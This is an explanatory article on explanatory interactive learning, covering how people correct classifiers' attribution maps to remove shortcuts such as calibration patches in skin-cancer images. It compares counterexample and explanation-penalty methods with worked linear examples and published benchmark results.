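# Correcting models through their explanations: benefits, costs and evidence

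## What does it mean to correct a model's explanation?

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a way of training machine-learning models in which a person corrects the reasons behind a model's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. The model classifies an example, a second program shows which parts of the example influenced the result, and the person marks any parts that the model wrongly used or wrongly ignored. Those marks become training data for the next version of the model.

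Skin-cancer diagnosis is a real example of the fault that the method targets. Many images in a widely used collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) show a coloured patch, used for colour calibration, near the edge of the frame. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found such patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard neural network on this collection. When they pasted patches into test images of malignant lesions, the share of these lesions that the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

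Someone who checked only the network's labels would have had little chance of noticing its reliance on the patches. The network correctly classified 99.9% of the benign test images that contained a patch. Confirming those correct labels would not have exposed the problem, because each was another example of a patch appearing with a benign lesion. The network did not depend on the patches alone, though. When Nauta and colleagues digitally replaced them with skin, it still classified 78.8% of those images correctly, so a correct label doesn't show how much the answer depended on the lesion and how much on the patch.

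### Shortcuts, maps and rationales

The patch is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as any correlation between the answer and an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Many papers use "confounder" for the same thing, although in the study of causation a confounder is a common cause that makes two things occur together.

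Under that definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what "in the intended way" means for the task. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the classifier is supposed to recognise the bird, but good evidence if it is supposed to classify by habitat. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to specify separately which features are legitimate. Ordinary training doesn't make this distinction, because it rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them, and a shortcut is often easier to learn or less noisy than the real signal.

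To correct a model's explanation, a person first needs to see what the model relied on. The usual way is an attribution map, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, by its influence on the prediction. The method that produces the map is called the explainer. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) name three common explainers in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. LIME, which works for any classifier, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple, readable model to the predictions. Input gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and they require a differentiable model, such as a neural network. GradCAM works only on convolutional networks, a family of image models, and gives a coarser map. For a benign image with a patch, a good map from any of these explainers would highlight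 the patch to the extent that the network used it.

A rationale, the human counterpart to the map, is the part of the input that a person marks as the reason for the right answer. For example, a dermatologist would outline the lesion.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how closely it matches the reason a person would give. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the prediction depends on. If a network uses the calibration chart to classify a lesion, a map that highlights the chart could be faithful even though it would look absurd to a dermatologist, while a map that highlights the lesion would look sensible but be false. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as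 a matter of degree, and they hold that people can't judge it by looking at the explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

The person in the loop can judge whether a map looks reasonable, but she can correct only what the explainer shows her. If the map omits the patch, she has nothing to object to. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that work on XIL generally assumes the explainer is correct, and that whether this holds is still an open question.

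### The four steps of the loop

Friedrich and colleagues divide the loop into four steps, which they call Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

The loop begins with a pool of examples that lack a label, an explanation or both. In the Select step, a person picks an example by hand, or a program picks one at random or by a rule, such as taking the examples on which the model is least certain. In the skin-cancer case, that rule would seldom have selected a benign image with a patch for a dermatologist to review, because Nauta and colleagues' network gave such images a probability of malignancy very close to zero.

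In the Explain step, the model predicts a label and the explainer produces a map to go with it. The person then sees the image, the label and the map together.

Obtain is the step at which she responds. She fixes the label if it is wrong, and she may add an explanation correction, meaning feedback on which parts of the stated reason are wrong or missing. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, who gave XIL its name, define the correction in their experiments as a set:

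C = { j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the user believes that part j is irrelevant }

Here wⱼ is the weight that the explainer assigns to part j of the input, so the set contains every part that has weight in the map but shouldn't. Under this definition, a person can mark the patch as a wrong reason but can't point to a feature of the lesion that the model ignored. Other methods accept the second kind of feedback, and some could take a sentence such as "never use the shape of this object". Friedrich and colleagues think that people usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than a right one. They also see a gap in each kind of feedback, because a model that stops using one bad cue may pick up another, and rewarding a model for using the lesion doesn't guarantee that it stops using the patch.

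In the Revise step, a program turns the feedback into a form the model can train on. It can add counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the irrelevant part changed and the label kept, or an explanation penalty, which is a term in the training loss that increases when the model's explanations conflict with the feedback. The example then leaves the pool, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

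### Three outcomes, and one that is missing

What the person has to do in a given round depends on what she finds. Teso and Kersting distinguish three outcomes:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The label and the explanation are both correct, and the person does nothing.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons.** The label is wrong, and the person supplies the correct one. Teso and Kersting take the explanation to be wrong as well, but they don't ask her to repair it.
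- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The label is correct and the explanation isn't, so the person supplies an explanation correction.

When a network correctly classifies a mole as benign because of the calibration chart in the image, its prediction is right for the wrong reasons. Such cases justify correcting explanations, because a system that collects only labels would count the prediction as correct and miss the faulty reasoning.

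The scheme leaves out the case of a wrong label with a sensible explanation. Teso and Kersting regard the explanation of a wrong prediction as "necessarily wrong", which seems too quick when the explanation is an attribution map. A network could use only the lesion and still call a melanoma benign, and the map would then highlight exactly the region a dermatologist would choose. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the underlying difficulty with a picture of a red sports car. If the map highlights the car, the prediction might depend on its being a car, a sports car, or red. Someone correcting the map can rule regions in or out, but can't tell from the map alone which property of a region the prediction depended on.

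### Labels only, or reasons gathered in advance

XIL grew out of active learning, a method for training models with fewer labels. *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) describes the standard version, in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples likely to be most informative, a teacher labels them, and the model retrains. The cycle is the same as in XIL, except that the teacher sees no explanation and usually no prediction. Teso and Kersting object that she can't tell what the model has learned so far or how her answers have changed it. Coactive learning, a related method, shows her the prediction but not the reasons for it. With either method, she could label an image with a patch "benign" without finding out whether the model had relied on the patch.

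Explanation-guided learning is broader than XIL and includes training on any human explanations, even those that annotators provide beforehand without any interaction. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives the typical training objective as a sum of three terms: the prediction error, the mismatch between the model's explanation and the human one, and a term that discourages overfitted or unreadable explanations. Readers may also see the approach called "explanation supervision" or "explanation alignment", two of the keywords of the survey *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024).

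If dermatologists outline the lesion in several thousand images before anyone has trained a network, they strictly speaking haven't corrected anything. They are responding to the images, and they would draw the same outlines whether or not the network later used the patches. Teso and colleagues count this against the approach because few datasets come with pixel-level or word-level annotations, whereas people correcting a model in a loop need to deal only with the faults it displays, which should mean far less work. But stored outlines can serve many models, and people can draw them without a faithful explainer.

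The distinction matters because much of the evidence offered for correcting explanations comes from explanation-guided learning. As Teso and colleagues point out, researchers developed several of the revision methods for stored annotations and only later moved them into the interactive loop. Even tests of the loop often replace the person with a simulated user, a program that supplies corrections from known answers. Such tests can show what a model does with good feedback, but not whether a person looking at the same map would have noticed the fault or given that feedback.

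### Where the idea came from

Two groups of researchers worked on the two halves of the idea. One group wanted more information from each annotator. Raghavan and colleagues asked people to pick out relevant words as well as label documents, and they cite a 1990 system by Croft and Das as a forerunner. A year later, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the rationale in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Their annotators highlighted the phrases in a film review that recommended seeing or avoiding the film. They reasoned that any of a review's many words might account for its label, and that a learning algorithm normally needs many reviews to find out which ones do. Highlighting phrases narrows the search, and they hoped it would be a better use of an annotator's time than labelling more reviews. One of the three researchers highlighted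 phrases in 1,800 reviews without seeing a model's explanation.

The other group studied interfaces, and wanted people to see the reasons for a model's predictions and respond to them. In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printed emails, each with a predicted folder and an explanation, and let them cross out, circle or write whatever might improve the predictions. The researchers had generated all the predictions beforehand, so the students' feedback didn't change a model. Kulesza and colleagues later built EluciDebug, an email sorter that displayed the words behind each decision and let users adjust their importance directly. Teso and colleagues call this approach, "explanatory debugging", the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning. It depended on a simple classifier whose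 workings a user could understand. In 2019 Teso and Kersting introduced the name and a method, CAIPI, for models whose workings people can't read directly. Their version used LIME to produce the explanations, though other explainers would work.

### What advocates hope for and what critics fear

Teso and Kersting start from a psychological account of trust, in which people trust an agent when they can judge its competence, understand it and redirect it if something goes wrong. They expect the loop to provide all of this and to produce better models, but the design alone doesn't guarantee any of these benefits.

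One argument for correcting explanations is that it improves models by removing shortcuts that labels leave in place. If so, a corrected model should stay accurate on a shifted test set, meaning test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Teso and colleagues also claim that a handful of explanations is often worth many labels. But three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long when they marked rationales as well as labels. At that rate, an explained example saves annotation time only if it is worth more than two labelled ones.

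Control is a benefit only if people use it well. An annotator may miss half of a patch or reject a valid cue. Raghavan and colleagues mention the token "ct", which is highly useful for recognising news reports about company earnings because it stands for "cents". A reader who doesn't know the abbreviation might well reject it as noise, and applying her correction would make the system worse.

Watching the explanations improve, or fail to improve, is meant to help a user judge how much to trust the model. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, worry that explanations may instead make the model look better than it is. Each map covers a single prediction, so a user who sees a series of sensible maps still learns little about how the model behaves in regions of the data from which she has seen no examples.

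A final concern is that training a network until its maps agree with a dermatologist's outlines might mainly change the maps, rather than what the network uses to decide. The maps would then highlight the lesion while the network still based its answer on the patch. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation would have become more plausible but less faithful. The dermatologist would be worse off than before the correction, because the only visible sign of the fault would be gone.

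## How does a correction change the model?

The Revise step can use a person's marks as counterexamples or as an explanation penalty. These methods suit different models and require different things from the explainer.

A two-feature example shows why ordinary training needs this help. Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the first feature is the real signal and the second is a shortcut. In every training example both features equal the target, so (1, 1) has target 1 and (2, 2) has target 2. Any weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. Training that starts from zero, or is set up to keep the weights small, settles on (0.5, 0.5). The model then outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the test input (1, −1), whose target is 1. More training data of the same kind won't help, because the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both fit every such example.

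### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI, the method that Teso and Kersting proposed, starts with a small set L of labelled examples, a large pool U of unlabelled ones and a budget of T rounds. It runs as follows:

1. Train a model f on L.
2. Pick an informative example x from U.
3. Compute the model's prediction, ŷ = f(x).
4. Run the explainer on that prediction.
5. Show the person x, ŷ and the explanation.
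6. Collect the correct label and the set C of components that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant.
7. Turn C into counterexamples.
8. Add x, its label and the counterexamples to L.
9. Remove x from U.
10. Train f again on the larger L, and go back to step 2 unless the budget has run out or the model is good enough.

In step 7, the program makes c copies of x for each component in C, where c is a constant that suits the application. Each copy keeps the label and changes one component, giving it a random value, some alternative value, or the value it has in another training example of the same class. The result is c × |C| new examples, where |C| is the number of components in the set. If a dermatologist marks a colour patch and a ruler in a benign image and c is 3, the program adds six images, all with the label "benign": three with a different patch and three with a different ruler.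 (Teso and Kersting's pseudocode adds only c examples per round, but their text gives c × |C|.)

Whether a correction works depends partly on how the program changes a component. Borrowing a value from the same class has no effect if the shortcut looks the same throughout that class, because the copy would be identical to the original. Changing only one component at a time can also fail, because a flexible model could fit all six images with the rule "benign if there is a patch or a ruler". In their version, Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by changing all the marked pixels in the same copy.

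Teso and Kersting explain why the copies work by considering a max-margin classifier, which looks for the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare. Let its score be w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b, where only the feature φ₁ is relevant. Two copies of the same example share a label and a value of φ₁ but have different values of φ₂, say s and s′. If both copies lie exactly on the margin, their scores must be equal:

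w₁φ₁ + w₂s + b = w₁φ₁ + w₂s′ + b, so w₂(s − s′) = 0

Since s and s′ differ, w₂ must be zero. If only one copy lies on the margin, the equation doesn't apply and the irrelevant feature can keep a nonzero weight. So Teso and Kersting claim only that counterexamples approximate the constraint w₂ = 0.

A single counterexample is enough to correct the two-feature model. Flipping the second feature of the training example (1, 1) and keeping the target gives (1, −1) with target 1. The original data require w₁ + w₂ = 1 and the new example requires w₁ − w₂ = 1, so only the weights (1, 0) fit both. The counterexample happens to be the test input, but the new weights are right for every other input too. For example, the model now outputs 3 for (3, −5).

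Other kinds of model have no such guarantee. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, analysed counterexamples for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Counterexamples made the forest's decision boundary more likely to move, but not always in a helpful direction. To address this, Slany uses a filter that detects outliers in the data and generates no counterexamples for them. Slany also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which a person's corrections carry too little weight among the other training data to affect the final model's predictions.

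Counterexamples are attractive mainly because they work with any model that can be retrained on new data, including models without gradients. Training takes longer in proportion to the number of copies. When Friedrich and colleagues added one copy of every image, training time rose from 96 to 178 seconds. Someone also has to decide how to change the marked part without changing the right answer. This is easy for a grey square but harder for a patient's age. Slany uses generative models to produce more plausible replacements, including for tables of data.

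In this route, the explainer only has to reveal the fault so that a person can mark it. It plays no part in the retraining, so the same counterexamples would work just as well if a dermatologist noticed the patch without a map. The explainer has a larger role in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), where the attribution map guides which parts of a training image the program replaces.

### Penalising the explanation

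Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, set out both routes in a single algorithm. The routes differ only in how they use the correction C. CAIPI converts it into new examples, while the alternative converts it into a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks the irrelevant parts of the example and is stored with it. The next round of training uses the mask in its loss.

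Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, give the general form of that loss:

prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error is the mismatch between the explainer's output for the current model and the person's feedback, and the number λ sets how much this error counts. Since the explanation depends on the model's weights, training can reduce the error by changing those weights.

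The best-known version is the "right for the right reasons" (RRR) loss, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons*:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes examples, k indexes classes and j indexes input features. The first term is the standard classification loss, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability ŷ. In the second term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person marked feature j of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, computed here on the model's log probabilities. It is squared, so large gradients in the marked region increase the loss whether they are positive or negative. Features outside the region add nothing to this term. The third term, weight decay, penalizes large weights θ.

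In the two-feature model, the gradient of the output with respect to the second feature is w₂, so marking that feature adds a penalty proportional to w₂². Any weights that add up to 1 still fit the data, but only (1, 0) also makes the penalty zero. Both routes therefore produce the same model, which outputs 1 on (1, −1).

With weight decay, the penalty shrinks w₂ but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose the decay is weak enough that the model still fits the data exactly. If the penalty and the decay have equal coefficients on w₂², w₂ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the penalty's coefficient is eight times as large, w₂ falls to 0.1 and the output on the test input is 0.8. The result depends on λ₁, and Ross and colleagues recommend a value that gives the first two terms similar magnitudes. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments. Friedrich and colleagues tuned five penalty and reward methods on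 one set of digit images, choosing the λ that gave each method the highest accuracy on a shifted test set. The best values ranged from 1 to 1,000,000. Someone correcting a real model may have no such test set, and may not know every shortcut it would need to exclude.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in the relevant region but chose to shrink those in the irrelevant region, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. Their loss also doesn't need a mask for every example, since an example with no marks adds nothing to the second term. They tested this on small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule.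 To make it learn the top-row rule, they had to mark the corners in roughly 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

Researchers can use the same loss to search for shortcuts that nobody has marked. Ross and colleagues train a model, automatically mark the features with the largest gradients, and train a second model that is penalized for using them. Repeating this produces several models that may be similarly accurate but rely on different features, and an expert can pick the one that relies on features that make sense.

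The RRR loss requires a model that can be differentiated more than once, because gradient descent has to differentiate a loss that already contains a gradient. This takes time and memory. The penalty also depends much more heavily on the explainer than counterexamples do, because training optimizes the explainer's output. Rieger and colleagues explicitly assume that the explanation method is truthful. If the explainer misses part of the model's reliance on the patch, the penalty doesn't directly reduce that part, and only tests can show whether a smaller penalty means different behaviour.

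### Other explainers, and rewards instead of penalties

Most later methods keep the general loss and replace one of its parts. Schramowski and colleagues moved the RRR penalty from the input pixels to the last convolutional layer, from which GradCAM builds its map. Friedrich and colleagues penalised the normalised GradCAM map itself. Both versions need less computation because they don't have to go all the way back to the pixels, but they share GradCAM's coarse resolution and its restriction to convolutional networks.

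*Right for Better Reasons* (RBR; Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each input gradient by a second quantity before squaring it. This quantity comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one of its training examples changed slightly. The full calculation requires inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives, so Shao and colleagues replace the inverse with the identity matrix, in effect leaving it out. They also allow a mark of −1 for features that the model should use more, but their printed loss squares the mark, so −1 and 1 would have the same effect.

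Estimates of RBR's training time vary. Shao and colleagues report that training a network with two tiny hidden layers took nine minutes with RBR and seven with RRR. Friedrich and colleagues found that RBR took at least twice as long as RRR on a larger convolutional network, and they had to cap the explanation loss to stop training from breaking down.

Rieger and colleagues designed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) to avoid gradients of gradients. CDEP splits each layer's output into the part that comes from a marked group of features and the part that comes from everything else. The group's part of the final layer's output is its importance score, and the loss adds the absolute difference between this score and the value that the person wants, usually zero. CDEP can also handle combinations of features. In one experiment on coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues set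 the target for every individual pixel to zero, so that the network could use only interactions between pixels. This pushed the network towards using the digit's shape instead of its colour.

Rieger and colleagues report that CDEP needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training, whereas even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles it. Friedrich and colleagues, however, found that CDEP needed the most GPU capacity of all the methods they compared. One possible reason for the difference is that Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers of their skin-cancer network and trained only the last ones, which CDEP makes easy.

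Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) trains a network to rank the regions of a picture by importance as people do. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) designed it, in *Taking a HINT*, for models that answer questions about pictures and often guess from the wording alone, replying "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The human feedback came from an earlier project in which people sharpened regions of a blurred picture until they could answer. For each pair of regions, if the network gives more importance to the one people found less useful, the loss grows by the difference between the network's two importance scores. Selvaraju and colleagues compare rankings because the human scores run from 0 to 1 while the network's have no upper limit. They measure importance for the correct answer rather than the predicted one, since it's hard to say what good evidence for a wrong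 answer would be.

Friedrich and colleagues tested a simpler version of HINT, which takes the squared difference between the normalised GradCAM map and a mask with ones on the right region and zeros elsewhere. They class it as a reward, but the formula also penalises activation outside the mask, so the two strategies partly overlap.

Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on one GPU, making 50 passes through 60,000 digit images. The table gives their measured training times. Ordinary training took 96 seconds.

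| Method | Explainer in the training loss | What the person marks | Suitable models | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | None | Wrong reasons | Any that can retrain | 178 |
| RRR | Input gradients | Wrong reasons | Differentiable | 492 |
| RRR with GradCAM | GradCAM | Wrong reasons | Convolutional | 291 |
| RBR | Input gradients × influence functions | Wrong reasons | Differentiable | 1,009 |
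| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Wrong reasons | Neural networks | 451 |
| HINT (simpler version) | GradCAM | Right reasons | Convolutional | 286 |

### Where larger models differ from the two-feature example

The two-feature model makes correction look easier than it is. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so a penalty at one training point controls the model's behaviour at all of them, whereas a neural network's gradient varies between inputs. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on two-dimensional data with a gradient penalty on the irrelevant feature. At every training point, the decision boundary ran almost parallel to that feature's axis, as intended. Between the points it curved, so the irrelevant feature could still change the prediction. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but smoothing the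 whole model can reduce accuracy.

Heo and colleagues prefer to train on altered inputs, as CAIPI does, but they choose the alterations differently. At each training step, their program searches for the change to the marked features that would raise the loss most, within a set limit, and trains the model on the altered input. Another version computes bounds on how much any permitted change could affect the output. This gives a firmer guarantee but scales poorly beyond networks of about four layers. On the toy data, this version produced a nearly straight decision boundary without weight decay.

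Altered inputs work less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model in which D irrelevant features all equal the target exactly, while the one relevant feature equals the target plus noise with variance 1/K. After training on random alterations, the relevant feature has weight K/(K + D). With K = 10, that is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.1 for ninety. With ninety, each irrelevant feature has a tiny weight, but together they outweigh the relevant one. An image can have thousands of irrelevant pixels, so Heo and colleagues recommend combining altered inputs with a gradient penalty.

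Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried a similar hybrid in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They inverted, recoloured or otherwise distorted everything outside the person in a photograph, added the altered photographs to the training set, and then trained the network with the RRR penalty. Because the masks marking the person included clothes, neither the altered photographs nor the penalty could discourage the network from judging gender by clothing, one of the stereotypes the researchers had hoped to address.

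A model may also have more than one shortcut. Suppose the two-feature model has a third feature, also identical to the others in training, so that the smallest weights that fit are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If a person marks only the third, the weights become (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the model relies on the remaining shortcut more than before. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves more generally that, in linear models with the smallest possible weights, removing one spurious feature can make the model more sensitive to another that is correlated with it. The person then has to run the loop again, and the next map may not show the second shortcut.

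### Training on the marked region alone

A simpler method is to cut each training input down to the region a person marked as relevant and train on that. A program might black out everything except the lesion, or delete every sentence of a review that contains no rationale. This works with any model that accepts the altered input and needs no extra computation during training. It also doesn't depend on the explainer, because people can mark the region without seeing the explainer's map.

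In the two-feature model, cutting down the input means setting the second feature to zero. The examples become (1, 0) with target 1, (2, 0) with target 2, and so on. A model that starts from zero learns the weights (1, 0), as with the other routes. But if a model has already learned (0.5, 0.5), the data can't correct w₂, because the second feature is now always zero. The first weight rises to 1 and the second stays at 0.5, unless weight decay slowly removes it, so the model outputs 1.5 on the original input (1, 1). It would therefore be safer to retrain an existing model from scratch on the cut-down inputs.

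New images arrive uncut after training. Either somebody has to mark the region in each one, perhaps with a second model that finds lesions, or the classifier has to classify full images unlike any it trained on. The classifier can also learn to use the cut itself as a shortcut, for instance if the blacked-out area is usually larger for benign lesions.

Deleting features also assumes that the marks are exactly right. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty instead because human marks may be imprecise. With a penalty, a feature that someone wrongly marks as irrelevant can still influence the prediction if it is useful enough, whereas the model never sees a deleted feature. Zaidan and colleagues had used a gentler form of deletion on film reviews. They removed the highlighted phrases from a copy of each review, kept the original in the training set, and required the classifier to be less certain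 about the copy than about the original.

### Correcting concepts

In the example of the red sports car, a user could not use any of these methods to make the model rely on shape rather than colour, because both occupy the same pixels. Concept-based models make such corrections possible by working in two stages. The first turns the raw input into scores for concepts that people understand, such as "red" or "has four wheels". The second combines the scores, usually as a weighted sum, to make the prediction. Teso and colleagues point out that either stage can be at fault and that each needs a different kind of feedback.

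If the concepts are sound but the model combines them badly, a person can mark a concept as irrelevant, and training can penalise that concept's weight much as RRR penalises a pixel's gradient. Stammer and colleagues built such a system by applying the RRR loss to a module that reasons about the objects in a scene. A person can give it feedback as a logical statement about those objects.

If a concept is faulty, the correction has to change the first stage. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's system, an expert judges whether an input belongs to a concept, for example whether a prescription for lorazepam contributes to the concept "depression". Bontempelli and colleagues work with networks that compare parts of an image with typical parts from the training data, and they let a person accept or reject each typical part with one click. Each such correction applies to every image in which the concept appears,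 whereas a mask applies to only one image.

The explanation that a person corrects in the second stage is close to faithful by design, because the prediction depends on the input almost entirely through the concept scores, but the first stage is usually still a black box. A skin-cancer model might output "irregular border" partly because there is no colour patch in the image, and the list of concepts would still look sensible. Developers also need a model with this structure and a set of concepts that covers the task. Teso and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem to be finding such concepts and tying them reliably to real data.

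### Editing rules

For data in tables, the explanation can be a set of rules that approximates the whole model, such as "approve the loan if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". A person can change a number in a rule, or add or delete a condition. The edit applies to every case the rule covers, and its intended effect is easier to predict than that of a penalty on gradients.

Teso and colleagues describe two ways of putting an edited rule into effect. One, Overlay, from Daly and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. It stores the original rule, the edited rule and a way of translating between them. When a new case falls under an edited rule, the program alters the case accordingly and checks whether the edit changes the model's prediction. For instance, if a bank lowers its minimum age from 26 to 24, the program could change a 25-year-old applicant's age to just above 26 before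 passing the case to the model. Overlay needs no retraining, but its results get worse when the edited rules move too far from what the model learned.

FROTE, from Alkan and colleagues, generates artificial examples that follow both the edited rules and the existing data, then retrains the model on them. It resembles CAIPI but uses a rule in place of a marked component, and it can handle larger changes than Overlay.

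Both methods can use almost any model as a black box, provided its inputs are meaningful to people. A dermatologist, for example, couldn't use a rule about the brightness of a single pixel. The rules must also describe the model reasonably well in the region the person wants to correct, but they don't have to reproduce it everywhere. If two experts make conflicting edits, someone has to choose between them before the program can apply either.

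## Do corrections improve models in controlled tests?

In a typical controlled test, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, let a program supply the corrections, and measure accuracy on a shifted test set. Corrections often restore most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Without a planted shortcut, the gains are smaller, and some studies found none.

### A planted shortcut with perfect feedback

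Teso and Kersting added a four-by-four-pixel square to a randomly chosen corner of every picture in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from the square alone. In the test images, the shade was random.

A network trained without corrections classified 97.8% of the training images correctly but only 48.2% of the test images. The researchers then added counterexamples with random values in the square. Test accuracy rose to 82.1% with one counterexample per training image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. The RRR penalty gave 85.3%. Training accuracy fell to between 90% and 94%, as expected if the network no longer relied on a cue that was always right in training.

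This test is about as favourable to correction as a test could be. The square indicated the class in every training image but was no use in the test images, so there was a lot of accuracy to recover. It sat in a corner, away from most of the clothing, so a program could change it without damaging the real evidence. The exact pixels were also known in advance, so the program could change them in every image without anyone first having to notice the square in an attribution map.

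The counterexamples also resembled the test images, because both had squares of random shade. With one counterexample per image, half of the training set looked like the test set, and with five, five-sixths of it did. This resemblance can't account for the whole gain, since the RRR penalty did nearly as well without any such images, but it means the program had advance information about how the test data would differ from the training data.

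Teso and Kersting also found that a correction can work on one model and fail on another. They reused Ross and colleagues' small coloured images, in which a rule about the corner pixels and a rule about the top row always assign the same label. A program corrected the classifier towards one rule or the other. They tested two kinds of linear support vector machine, a max-margin classifier. The L2 kind keeps the sum of squared weights small, which tends to spread weight over many features. The L1 kind keeps the sum of absolute weights small, which tends to leave most weights at zero. Each of the 300 features represented a pair of pixels that might share a colour, and either rule needs only a few of these features.

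Corrections had little effect on the L2 machine. Teso and Kersting attribute this to the machine having too much freedom, so that it could still learn both rules. The L1 machine leaned towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer features. It moved clearly towards the corner rule when corrections favoured that rule, and it learned the top-row rule faster when they favoured the top row. So a correction rules out some solutions, but the model and its training method determine which of the remaining ones it learns.

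### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared six correction methods under the same conditions. Two of their datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of Fashion-MNIST clothing, had planted squares like Teso and Kersting's. Each had 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The third dataset consisted of about 21,000 skin images from the 2019 ISIC collection, where the coloured patches were already present. They trained a small convolutional network on the images with planted squares and used VGG16, a larger network already trained on everyday photographs, for the skin images. They used ready-made masks as feedback for every training image, without human participants, and ran each experiment five times.

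The skin image experiment used two test sets with the same malignant images. In one, none of the benign images had a patch, and in the other all of them did. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Digits with squares | Clothing with squares | Skin, no patches | Skin, patches on benign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – |
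| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 92.6 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| RRR with GradCAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| HINT (simpler version) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 92.8 |

On the digits, every method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the squares. On the clothing, RRR, RBR and counterexamples came within two points of the network trained without squares, or slightly passed it. CDEP and RRR with GradCAM were still more than ten points short, although Friedrich and colleagues write that all methods except HINT recovered the lost accuracy. The scores of the penalty and reward methods are also best cases, because the researchers had tuned λ on shifted test data.

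No method raised accuracy on the skin images without patches, and RBR lowered it by eight points. Part of the reason may be that this test is mild, since removing the patch takes away a helpful cue without adding a misleading one. Friedrich and colleagues didn't include the dangerous case, a malignant lesion beside a patch, in either test set, though Nauta and colleagues had already created such images by pasting in patches.

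The networks also seem to have kept using the patches. After ordinary training, accuracy was 4.6 points higher when the benign images had patches than when they didn't. A network that didn't use patches should have no such gap, unless images with patches are easier for some other reason. Two of the six correction methods reduced the gap, to 3.9 points for RRR with GradCAM and 4.4 for CDEP. The other four increased it, to 5.1 for counterexamples and for HINT, 6.1 for RRR and 14.2 for RBR.

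### Each method looks best under its own explainer

Besides measuring accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues introduced a "wrong reason" score, the share of the marked region that an attribution map highlights. They scale the map's positive values to between 0 and 1, then count the marked pixels that exceed a threshold, such as the average value over all the maps in the test set. A score of 100% means the map highlights the whole square or patch.

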